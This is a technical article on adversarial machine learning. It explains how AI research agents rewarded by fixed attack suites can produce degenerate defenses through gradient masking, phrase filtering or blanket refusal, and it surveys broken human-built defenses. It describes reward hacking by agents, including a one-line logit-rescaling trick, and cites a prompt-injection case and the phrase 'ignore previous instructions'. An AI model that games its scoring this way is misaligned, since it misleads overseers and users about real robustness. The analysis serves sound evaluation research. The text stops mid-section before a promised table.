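# Gradient masking and overfitting to fixed attack suites by AI agents that build defenses

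## Attacks, defenses and an agent paid by a score

Adversarial machine learning is the study of inputs designed to make a model fail, and of defenses against them. Researchers usually grade a defense by running a list of known attacks against the defended model and counting how many succeed. AI agents can now do this kind of research themselves, including proposing a method, writing the code, running the experiment and revising the method based on the result. An agent rewarded for reducing the number of successful attacks can do so by making the model hard to fool, or by making the listed attacks fail while other attacks still work. Gradient masking is the best-studied form of the second outcome. Many attacks use the model's gradient to calculate which way to change an input. A defense that masks the gradient makes this calculation unreliable, but the inputs that fool the model still exist.

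### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They shifted the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no change, but the image classifier GoogLeNet classified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the pictures.

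The shifts mislead the classifier because of their direction. For each pixel, Goodfellow and his co-authors computed whether brightening or darkening it would increase the classifier's error, then shifted the pixel in that direction. They called this the fast gradient sign method. Suppose a model adds up *n* pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of average size *m*. Shifting every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight changes the sum by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so a classifier that copes well with grainy photographs can still fail on a picture that looks perfect.

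The same paper evaluates a defense, adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. On a dataset of handwritten digits, this cut the error rate on fast-gradient-sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Attacks on language models consist of text. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists common techniques: asking the model to play a character without scruples, telling it to begin its reply by agreeing, and writing the request in an encoding the model can read but its safety training did not cover.

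*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompt injections, which defeat the user's wishes, from jailbreaks, which defeat the model designer's. In a prompt injection, an attacker might plant text in a message or web page that an assistant reads on someone's behalf, and the assistant treats the text as an instruction. One injection that worked for Nasr and colleagues was written as an access policy requiring a credential check before the user's task. The "check" consisted of inviting a stranger into the company's chat workspace. NIST calls an attack through outside material *indirect* prompt injection, and uses *direct* prompt injection for cases where a user types instructions that override the application's.

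Some defenses add text to the prompt. Prompt Sandwiching, for instance, repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model still follows it. Others train the model on examples of attacks, much as adversarial training does for image models.

### Threat models and success rates

No model withstands an attacker who can change the input without limit, because the attacker could replace the panda photograph with one of a gibbon. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues break down into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). For an image classifier, the attacker's goal might be to cause any wrong label, and the capability might be to change each pixel by at most ε. Without a threat model, they argue, a defender's claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

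Attackers differ in how much they know about the model and its defense. A white-box attacker knows the defense and the model's design and weights (the numbers it learned in training), and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs, and it matters whether those outputs include the model's internal scores or just the final text. Gray-box attackers fall in between. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that researchers most often test in the white-box setting because it allows the strongest attacks and so measures a defense most accurately. Carlini and colleagues add Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the defense works, and should keep secret only something small and easy to replace, such as a key.

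Most results in this field are reported as one of two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that make the defended model do what the attacker wants. Robust accuracy, which researchers use for classifiers, is the share of inputs the model still gets right under attack. Robust accuracy generally falls as ASR rises. If a classifier labels 90% of pictures correctly without an attack and 45% with one, the attack succeeded on half of the pictures the classifier would otherwise have labeled correctly, an ASR of 50%. Neither number means much without its threat model, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, warns against comparing success rates across threat models.

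### Projected gradient descent

The workhorse among attacks on image classifiers is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. In their formula, with Δ for the set of allowed changes, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

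Here *x* is the original picture, *y* its correct label, and *x*ᵗ the altered picture after *t* steps. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model is, and θ stands for the model's weights, which the attacker does not change. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives how fast the loss would rise as each pixel's value increased. The function sgn reduces each entry of the gradient to +1 or −1 according to its sign, or to 0 where the gradient is zero. The step size α sets how much each pixel's value changes per step. The projection Π replaces a picture outside the threat model with the nearest allowed one.

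Suppose a pixel starts at 0.500, the limit ε is 0.031 and α is 0.010. If brightening the pixel raises the loss at every step, its value goes to 0.510, 0.520 and 0.530. The next step would reach 0.540, and the projection pulls it back to 0.531. (The attack climbs the loss; the word "descent" is there because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

The attacker wants the allowed change with the highest loss, and PGD searches for it. Mądry and colleagues tested this search by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures. The final losses were close together, and they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also granted that PGD might miss isolated inputs with much higher loss. A successful PGD search therefore proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed one doesn't rule it out. The search can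 easily fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. If a defense rounds pixel values in a way that makes the gradient zero everywhere, the sgn in the PGD formula returns 0, and the picture never moves from its starting point, however many steps the attacker runs.

The choice of attack matters even when the attacks are closely related. A classifier trained on fast-gradient-sign examples becomes very robust to that one-step attack but breaks down completely under PGD, as Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) when discussing Mądry and colleagues' results.

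No attack method is equally dependable for text. Words can't be changed by small amounts, and Nasr and colleagues still found gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable in 2025. They had more success with automated search, attackers that learn from feedback, and human attackers. Much published work takes an easier approach and tests each defense against a fixed set of prompts that worked on an earlier model.

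### What a fixed suite can and cannot measure

Such a file is a fixed attack suite: a set of attacks, with their settings and budgets, that someone chose before the defense existed and does not change in response to it. Call the suite *S*, and call the set of all attacks that the threat model allows *T*. For a defense *D* and an attack *a*, write ASR(*D*, *a*) for the attack's success rate. Then, as long as every attack in *S* respects the threat model,

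$$\max_{a \in S} \mathrm{ASR}(D,a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in T} \mathrm{ASR}(D,a)$$

Every attack on the left also appears on the right, so the maximum on the right cannot be smaller. The worst result over the suite can therefore equal the worst result over all attacks or understate it. Many evaluations average over the suite, which can lower the figure further but cannot raise it.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, stated the same relation in terms of loss and called the difference between its two sides the model's *obscurity* to the attacks in use. They contrasted this with ordinary testing, where accuracy measured on a random sample is as likely to be too high as too low, and more data improves the estimate. Testing against a fixed set of attacks errs in one direction, toward overstating robustness, and more data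 does not correct this. A hundred thousand more test images would measure the success rate of the attacks in *S* very precisely but give no information about the attacks outside it.

Now let an agent's reward be one minus the worst ASR over the suite. With ASR_S and ASR_T for the two maxima, simple algebra splits that reward:

$$1 - \mathrm{ASR}_S \;=\; \underbrace{(1 - \mathrm{ASR}_T)}_{\text{robustness}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\mathrm{ASR}_T - \mathrm{ASR}_S)}_{\text{gap}}$$

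Robustness and the gap raise the reward at exactly the same rate. Suppose the suite and the best attack in *T* each succeed in 90% of attempts against an undefended model. One defense lowers both rates to 40% and scores 0.60. Another leaves the best attack at 90% but cuts the suite's success to 5%, and scores 0.95. Anyone who goes by the score will pick the second, which is a degenerate defense because it lowers the measured ASR without a matching fall in the success of the best available attack. Most real cases will be mixtures, since a defense can be somewhat more robust than what came before and still get most of its score from the gap.

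The gap between an agent's score on a fixed attack suite and the robustness of its defense can be nearly the whole reward. Nasr and colleagues tested Prompt Sandwiching and a similar defense, Spotlighting, against the prompt injections that come with a public benchmark, and measured attack success rates as low as 1%. Their own search-based attack, tuned against each defense, succeeded more than 95% of the time on both. An attack success rate of 1% on the suite would earn a reward of 0.99, of which less than 0.05 would reflect robustness.

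A language model that refuses every request has a jailbreak ASR of zero against every attack, so its gap is also zero, but nobody would want to use it. Designers of such rewards therefore need a utility gate. This rule rejects a defense that harms ordinary performance or refuses too many harmless requests, but it does not reduce the gap.

### The agent's loop

A research agent receives this reward many times. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic in which an agent reads a survey of the literature, picks a method, writes the code and trains the model with it. A separate program then scores the result on a set of safety benchmarks, and the agent uses the score to choose its next attempt. Each attempt starts in a fresh session, with a memory file of what the agent has tried and how it scored.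 *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen and colleagues) describes agents that propose, test and iterate in much the same way on a different problem. Engineers call this procedure hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing the method and keeping the changes that raise the score.

"Reward" has two meanings in this setting. It can mean the score that the agent reads and tries to raise during a single project. This score affects only which code survives, and the agent's weights don't change. Reward can also mean the signal that trains the agent. In reinforcement learning, a developer runs the agent through many projects and adjusts its weights after each batch, so that whatever it did in the high-scoring runs becomes more likely. One system can use both. The learning attacker of Nasr and colleagues is a language model that receives the scores of its earlier attempts when it writes the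 next one, and a training algorithm also uses those scores to update the model's weights.

Degenerate defenses do damage under either meaning, but the damage can spread further when the score trains the agent. If the score only guides a project, the result is one bad defense. Someone may deploy it and trust it too much, which is serious, but a person can attack it before anyone relies on it, and the next project starts with the same agent as before. Training on the score instead gives the agent a habit of exploiting gaps in how its work is scored. Suppose a developer lets the agent try the same task eight times, and seven attempts score about 0.60 through modest gains in robustness while one scores 0.95 by exploiting a gap in the attack suite. Common training algorithms compare the attempts, so they would make the choices behind the 0.95 more likely and those behind the other seven less likely.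 This would happen across thousands of projects that nobody has time to inspect. The agent may then carry the habit into work that isn't scored by an attack suite. How far such habits spread is an empirical question, but nothing comparable can happen if the agent's weights don't change.

An agent can hack its reward without wanting to cheat. Here, a reward hack is any way of raising the score that does not serve the score's purpose, whatever the agent intended. Human researchers have masked gradients by accident. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that some defenses break gradient-based attacks by design and others unintentionally, because of how the network works. An agent could read a paper that recommends cleaning up images before classification, add such a step in good faith, see the score rise and keep it. Its notes would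 contain no plan to deceive, so a monitor that searches its reasoning for bad intent would find nothing. The step would still be a reward hack if the score rose only because the step removed the gradient that PGD relies on.

How reliably would an agent rewarded for its score on a fixed attack suite produce degenerate defenses, and which rewards would remove the incentive to build them?

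## How a defense can lower its measured attack success without being robust

A low measured ASR can mean that the attack's search missed inputs that still fool the model. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defense can disrupt the search of a gradient-based attack. The gradient may be missing or wrong (*shattered*), change at random from one run to the next (*stochastic*), or become too small or too large to use (*vanishing* or *exploding*). They use the term *obfuscated gradients* when the defense's design makes such problems unavoidable, as it did in seven of the nine defenses they examined from one 2018 conference. Gradient masking is a wider term that also covers models whose training happened to leave them with useless gradients. A defense can also lower its ASR in ways that don't involve gradients, by blocking the suite's attacks based on their surface features or by refusing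 nearly everything.

### Shattered gradients

Suppose a classifier takes a single number *x* and labels it positive if it exceeds 0.5. The input is 0.54, and the attacker may move it to anywhere from 0.48 to 0.60. The loss is 0.5 − *x*, which rises as *x* falls toward the wrong label, and its gradient is −1 everywhere. PGD with a step size of 0.02 therefore moves the input from 0.54 to 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48, where the label is negative and the attack succeeds.

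Now the defender rounds *x* to the nearest 0.02 before classifying it. The rounded value stays constant at 0.54 for any *x* between 0.53 and 0.55, so PGD computes a gradient of zero at 0.54 and stays there. The measured ASR falls from 100% to 0%. But the attacker can still move *x* to 0.48, which the classifier still labels negative. The rounding has made the classifier slightly easier to fool. Anything below 0.51 now rounds to 0.50 or less, so a move of just over 0.03 is enough, whereas the undefended classifier required 0.04.

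Defenses for real images shatter gradients in the same way when they compress a picture as a JPEG or reduce its number of colors. Thermometer encoding also does this by replacing each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged.

The standard remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced. The attacker runs the real defense forward, and uses a smooth substitute only when computing the gradient. Let *q* be the step without a useful derivative, *f* the loss as computed from that step's output, and *s* a smooth function close to *q*. Then

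$$\nabla_x f(q(x)) \;\approx\; J_s(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=q(x)}$$

where *J*ₛ is the matrix of derivatives of *s*. If *q* changes its input only a little, as rounding and JPEG compression do, *s* can simply be the identity function. The matrix then drops out, and the attacker takes the gradient at the rounded input and applies it to the original one. In the example, 0.54 rounds to 0.54, the gradient there is −1, and *x* moves to 0.52 and then to 0.50, where the label flips. Each step is slightly off, so BPDA often takes more iterations than plain PGD. Athalye and colleagues also found that the substitute has to stay out of the forward pass. Using it in both directions made their attacks much weaker or useless.

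A poor substitute can make BPDA fail as well. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt a defense called Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which puts each picture through a random sequence of alterations. BaRT's designers had tested it with BPDA, using small neural networks trained to imitate the alterations. The rebuilt defense kept 52% accuracy against that attack. Replacing the networks with the identity function lowered accuracy to 36%, and using exact derivatives wherever they existed lowered it to 25%. The networks worked poorly partly because each output pixel depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so they could not reproduce a crop that shifts the picture further than that. Mucsányi and colleagues still counted BaRT among the best defenses in 2023, relying on its designers'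 results.

An evaluator who suspects masking might try random points instead of following the gradient. If PGD starts at a random point in the rounded classifier's allowed range, it stays there, so it succeeds only if that point lies between 0.48 and 0.51. This interval covers 0.03 of the 0.12 range, so one random start succeeds 25% of the time, and at least one of ten succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, about 94%.

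A random start is an easy fix only when the attacker has a single number to change. Suppose the classifier rounds *d* pixels, each starting at 0.54, and compares their average with 0.5. An attacker who lowers every pixel to 0.48 succeeds for any *d*. A random start raises some pixels and lowers others, and the changes mostly cancel. With ten pixels, about one random start in 7,700 succeeds. With a hundred, fewer than one in a billion do. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves a more general result. If the boundary between the classes is flat or curves only gently, one must typically go about √*d* times as far to change the label in a random direction as in the worst direction. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the factor is about 388. In experiments, *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) also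 found that a random direction very rarely leads to an adversarial example in a deep network. According to *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023), detecting the weakness by random perturbation may take computation that grows exponentially with *d*.

### Stochastic gradients

A randomized defense might resize each picture by a random amount, add noise to it or switch off a random set of neurons. PGD computes its gradient and chooses its step for one random draw, but the defense then uses a different one. Suppose that one pixel's gradient has a steady part of 1 plus a normally distributed random part with a standard deviation of 3. With a single draw, PGD moves the pixel in the right direction only 63% of the time. Averaging the gradient over 30 draws shrinks the random part by a factor of √30, to about 0.55, and PGD then moves the pixel in the right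 direction 97% of the time.

This averaging is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, devised it for physical objects, where the camera angle and the lighting vary. They 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier took for a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. An attacker on a randomized defense is in the same position as the maker of that turtle, knowing the range of possible draws but not which one will come up. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. At every step the attacker therefore makes *n* fresh draws, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, computes the gradient of the loss ℓ under each, and takes the mean:

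$$\frac{\nabla_x \ell(x;r_1)+\cdots+\nabla_x \ell(x;r_n)}{n} \;\approx\; \nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\ell(x;r)\big]$$

PGD then uses this mean instead of the gradient from a single draw. If the random alteration also shatters gradients, the attacker computes each term in the sum with BPDA.

A randomized classifier still has adversarial examples because its average over random draws is an ordinary deterministic classifier. *Stochastic Security* (2020) makes this point and concludes that a fair evaluation has to attack the average. It gives 10 to 30 as the usual number of draws.

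Randomness may add some real robustness, because an altered picture that must work across many draws generally has to differ more from the original, as Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues found. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, measured how much it adds by making three well-known randomized defenses use the same noise every time. Two of them, including randomized smoothing (which adds noise to prove a guarantee), stayed about as robust as before. The third cleans pictures by adding noise and removing it with an image-generating model. Its robust accuracy fell from 88% to 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but was 83% when it alternated between two patterns and returned to its full level with three. Most of the protection therefore came from the deterministic parts. Lucas and colleagues add that randomness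 lets the attacker succeed by submitting the same picture repeatedly. If the model labels an altered picture correctly with probability *p*, it does so *N* times in a row with probability *p*ᴺ. At *p* = 0.9, the chance that it labels all of 20 submissions correctly is 12%.

Fixing the seed and raising *n* until the attack stops improving will expose many of these defenses, but not all. Sitawarin and colleagues also tuned a random-transformation defense of their own to be as strong as they could make it, with 89% accuracy on unattacked pictures from ten classes. AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, lowered accuracy only to 85%, even with EOT added. A plain EOT attack lowered it to 71%, and their own attack, which uses a different loss and optimizer to cope with noisy gradients, lowered it to 6%. If ASR is measured only on pictures the classifier originally got right, an agent whose reward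 was one minus the ASR on AutoAttack would have received 0.96 for this defense, when the correct reward was at most 0.07.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Some defenses "purify" a picture in a loop, with each step moving it closer to an image that is typical under a generative model. The gradient through this loop is a product with one factor per step, so it can become too small or too large to be of much use to an attack. For example, a hundred factors of 0.8 multiply to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a hundred factors of 1.2 multiply to about 8 × 10⁷.

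The attacker can treat the whole loop as the identity function and apply BPDA, or avoid the loop. Athalye and colleagues call the second approach *reparameterization*. If the loop *g* leaves unchanged any picture that the generative model can produce, then *g*(*h*(*z*)) = *h*(*z*), where *z* is the model's input and *h*(*z*) is the picture it produces. The attacker can then search over *z* without differentiating through *g*. The attack succeeds if one of these pictures is close to the original and gets the wrong label.

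Gradients can also vanish without a loop. A classifier computes a score for each class, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes that the derivative of a probability *p* with respect to its own score is *p*(1 − *p*). This derivative approaches 0 as *p* approaches 0 or 1. If there are two classes and one score is 10 points higher than the other, the leading class has a *p* of 0.99995 and a derivative of about 0.00005. If the lead is 40 points, standard number formats round *p* to exactly 1, so the computed derivative is exactly 0.

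An agent could exploit this with one line of code, by multiplying the final layer's weights by 1,000. Every score grows by the same factor, so the highest score stays the highest, and the classifier's labels and adversarial examples don't change. But the highest score's lead grows from, say, 5 to 5,000, and an attack that works from the probabilities gets a gradient of zero on almost every picture the classifier labels correctly. An evaluator can fix this just as easily by computing the loss from the scores, without the softmax.

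Defensive distillation, an early defense, also trains a network to output extreme probabilities. It blocked the attack it was designed to stop, but *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) reports that a small correction to that attack was enough to show that the network was no more secure than an undefended one.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) points out that models with masked gradients often remain vulnerable to attacks that need no gradients, so an evaluator who does not know which kind of masking to expect can try those attacks. Athalye and colleagues list this vulnerability among five warning signs of masking, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that all five miss.

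### Suite-specific filtering

Suppose a suite holds 500 stored prompt injections, and nearly all of them contain some form of "ignore previous instructions". A filter that blocks this phrase brings the measured attack success rate close to zero. But an attacker who writes "the earlier guidance no longer applies" gets past the filter, and the model behind it is as likely as before to follow the injected instructions.

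A filter can arrive at the same rule by training. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, state the condition in terms of mutual information, *I*, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Let *z* be the training label (benign or attack) and φ(*x*) a surface feature of the prompt, such as a word or its position. When

$$I(\varphi(x);z) \;\gg\; I(\text{intent}(x);z)$$

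training can reach a low error by relying on φ and ignoring intent. Taken literally this condition is too strict. If the labels are correct, intent determines them completely, and no surface feature can carry more information than that. A weaker condition is enough: φ predicts the labels about as well as intent does and is easier to learn. A fixed attack suite with a house style will usually meet it.

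Researchers can detect this kind of filter by rewording an attack while keeping its harmful intent, or by removing the harm while keeping the wording. Li and colleagues ran the second test. They put two unrelated, harmless exam questions into one prompt and gave it to a version of the language model Llama 3 trained with StruQ, a training method against prompt injection. The model refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Without StruQ, it refused the second question 4% of the time. The injected instruction often comes late in the prompt in the training data, and the model had apparently learned to refuse whatever comes late.

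The evidence on trigger words is more mixed. Li and colleagues tested five filter models on 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. One of them, ProtectAIv2, rejected 54% of the prompts, and 24% after the words were removed, so the words caused more than half of its rejections. Removing the words made almost no difference for another filter, Deepset, which rejected 88% of the prompts with them and 87% without.

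### Blanket refusal

Deepset also rejected 66% of ordinary harmless prompts, so it was more than halfway to refusing everything. A defense that rejects two-thirds of all prompts, regardless of content, will cut the ASR of any stored suite by about two-thirds. An attacker can get past it by rewording the prompt. If each new wording has an independent 66% chance of rejection, ten wordings will all be rejected less than 2% of the time.

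A model that refuses every request stops every attack, so only the harmless requests in a utility gate can reveal the problem, and those requests have to be varied. When exam questions came first in the prompt, the StruQ model answered 60% correctly, compared with 68% for the undefended model, and that drop might well pass a utility gate. When the questions came second, it answered 5% correctly, compared with 62% for the undefended model.

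An image classifier can get an ASR of zero by giving every picture the same label. No attack can change its output, and the usual way of calculating ASR excludes pictures that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Robust accuracy is the safer metric to reward here because it counts those pictures as errors. On a test with ten equally common classes, the constant classifier's robust accuracy is 10%.

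### What each route costs

Rounding, compression and rescaling the final layer take a few lines of code and no training, and rescaling doesn't reduce accuracy. Random alterations reduce accuracy somewhat, and if the defense averages over many draws, each prediction requires running the model many times. A phrase filter seems to have almost no drawbacks unless someone counts the harmless prompts it blocks.

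Making a model robust takes a lot of computation. Mucsányi and colleagues calculate that adversarial training with a *T*-step PGD attack takes *T* + 1 forward and backward passes per batch, where ordinary training takes one, and it may also need more passes through the data. With ten steps, one run uses as much computation as eleven ordinary ones. Adversarial training also needs a larger model and lowers accuracy on unattacked images. An agent with a fixed compute budget could try many masking tricks with the same computation.

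Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, allow a direct comparison. One of the defenses they tested, logit squeezing, is a cheap addition to ordinary training that discourages large scores. They found that it pits the loss surface with local peaks where PGD gets stuck. These are their results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with pixel changes of up to 16 levels out of 255:

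| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy, default PGD | Robust accuracy, strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial training | 65.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |

The default attack takes ten steps from one starting point, and the strongest takes 400 steps, each twice as large, from each of 100 random starting points. Of the eight training methods compared, logit squeezing had the highest robust accuracy under the default attack and lost almost no ordinary accuracy, but it ranked sixth under the strongest attack. An agent rewarded for robust accuracy under the default attack would choose logit squeezing over adversarial training because it scores higher, has better ordinary accuracy and uses less compute.

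On handwritten digits the order was reversed. Adversarial training scored 95.2% under the default attack and logit squeezing 70.6%, so the same reward would have steered an agent to the real defense. Under the strongest attack they scored 88.0% and 5.0%. Adversarial training works very well on digits because they are easy. In the CIFAR-10 experiment it barely worked, and under the strongest attack it did worse than the 10% that a classifier gets by always predicting the same label. Two datasets are not many, but it makes sense that a fixed suite favors masking on problems where the real defense scores badly, which are also the problems on which someone would want a research agent's help.

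### Which suites reward which routes

A suite can only reward a defense for defeating attacks of the kind it contains.

| Suite | Masking by shattered or vanishing gradients | Randomness | Suite-specific filtering | Blanket refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored prompts or pictures | No | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient attacks, rerun on each defense with fixed settings | Yes | Yes | If the attack leaves the filter out of its gradient | Yes |
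| Search by queries, rerun on each defense with a fixed budget | Partly | Yes | Less, since the search can move away from what the filter blocks | Yes |

Suites of stored prompts, which are common for language models, use no gradients, so an agent gains nothing by hiding them. The concern is that it will filter or refuse prompts instead. With stored images, a JPEG compression step can earn reward by damaging the adversarial images, which often stop working after a small change in size or angle. Against PGD, the same step would earn reward by shattering the gradient, and the agent might describe the step the same way in its notes in both cases.

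Query-based attacks don't read the gradient, but many estimate it by comparing the model's scores at nearby inputs. On the rounded classifier, 0.540 and 0.541 give the same score, so the estimate is zero, but comparing values 0.02 apart would work. Mucsányi and colleagues count 120,001 queries for one full estimate on a color image of 200 by 200 pixels. A defense that merely slows the search down can therefore also score well against a suite with a modest query budget. Mosbach and colleagues tried one attack of this type on the handwritten digits and measured 54.1% robust accuracy for logit squeezing, far above the true figure of 5.0% or less.

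If the agent may submit only weights, for a network whose code the evaluator controls, it cannot use any method that depends on extra code, such as rounding, compression, random alterations, purification loops, or phrase lists and filter models in front of the main model. It also cannot add custom components inside the network. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes one such component, *k*-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the *k* largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. By design, tiny changes to the input alter which values survive, which makes the output jump and the gradient useless.

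Restricting the agent to submitting weights still leaves several of these methods available, because they need no special code. One is rescaling the final layer, though an evaluator can defeat this by computing the loss from the scores. Logit squeezing is harder to detect because it leaves nothing unusual in the code. On the digits, Mosbach and colleagues needed larger steps, more of them and 10,000 random starts per picture to reduce accuracy under attack from 70.6% to 5.0%. A language model can also learn to refuse based on position or topic, as the StruQ model did, or to refuse almost everything. The restriction also excludes some legitimate defenses, including randomized smoothing, which needs code to add the noise and count the votes.

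## The record of broken defenses by human researchers

Between 2017 and 2020, three studies attacked defenses published by human researchers with methods tailored to each one, and broke nearly all of them. These results give a rough base rate for how often people who try to lower a measured attack success rate produce a degenerate defense. How well this rate predicts what research agents will do depends on how the studies chose the defenses and why those defenses failed.

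### How the studies chose their defenses

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for recognizing and rejecting adversarial examples, taken from the first seven papers released on the subject. They got past all ten with attacks that used full knowledge of the detector. Five of the methods added no robustness. The best one switches off random neurons and rejects a picture if the network's answers vary too much. On CIFAR-10 it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, but a person still couldn't see them.

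Athalye and colleagues examined the defenses accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference, except two that came with mathematical proofs and one whose designers claimed protection only against black-box attackers. Of the remaining nine, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partly.

| Defense | Dataset | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the 2018 attack |
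|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 33% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | – | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | – | 5% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Handwritten digits | 96% | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | – | 47% |
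| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

(A dash marks a missing or non-comparable figure. In the last row, pixel changes can be only half as large as in the other CIFAR-10 rows.) Both defenses that held up train on adversarial examples, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute what the designers had reported about them. The detector's designers told Athalye and colleagues that it was not meant as a defense.

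Later work revised two of these rows. Stochastic activation pruning switches off neurons at random, and its designers averaged the network's output over many random draws. Carlini omitted the averaging when he rebuilt the defense for the 2018 study. Dhillon, one of the defense's designers, later checked the result with him. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) reports that the 2018 attack mostly failed against the correct version, even with more than 10,000 steps. But pictures made to fool the undefended network also fooled the defended one 70% of the time, which suggested masking. When Dhillon and Carlini computed gradients as if no neurons had been switched off, accuracy fell to 0.1%. The 2018 study was therefore right that the defense could be broken, although its evidence was faulty. The error came to light only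 because both sides had published their code.

Defense-GAN uses a generative model to remove adversarial changes from images. The best attack known in 2018 left it with 55% accuracy. In *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017, revised 2019), Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues searched over the generative model's inputs and lowered that accuracy to 3% under the same limit on changes to the image. The earlier result had overstated the defense's robust accuracy by 52 percentage points.

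Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen peer-reviewed defenses from three leading conferences, each illustrating a distinct idea. Nearly all of the designers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defense they had initially selected, and they weakened all thirteen. The designers of twelve defenses confirmed the results, and the designers of the other didn't reply.

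### Why the defenses failed

The table below sorts the failures by the main weakness that the successful attack exploited. An "incomplete attack" is one that the designers could have made succeed by running more steps, choosing better settings or attacking the whole defense instead of part of it.

| Study | Masked gradients | Randomness | Detection | Incomplete attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 (ten failures) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
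| 2018 (seven failures) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2020 (thirteen failures) | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Some of these assignments are debatable because many of the defenses had more than one weakness. For example, the best detector from 2017 also relied on randomness, and some of the input transformations from 2018 were both random and non-differentiable.

Gradient masking sometimes came from a programming detail. One defense from 2020 combined several networks through a chain of logarithms and exponentials that made the gradient numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary steps and strengthened the attack, and accuracy fell from 57% to under 5%. The designers had checked for masking, and took the fall in accuracy as they allowed larger changes as evidence that the robustness was real. But accuracy was still nearly 40% when every pixel could change by half of its full range, which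 is enough to turn any picture into a uniform gray.

Masking can also damage a defense that works. Adversarial training needs an attack to generate its training examples, and if a second defense masks the gradient, that attack finds only weak examples. The model then never learns to resist strong ones. This happened with thermometer encoding, with *k*-Winners-Take-All, and with ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture. The figures are for CIFAR-10, with changes of about 8 levels out of 255:

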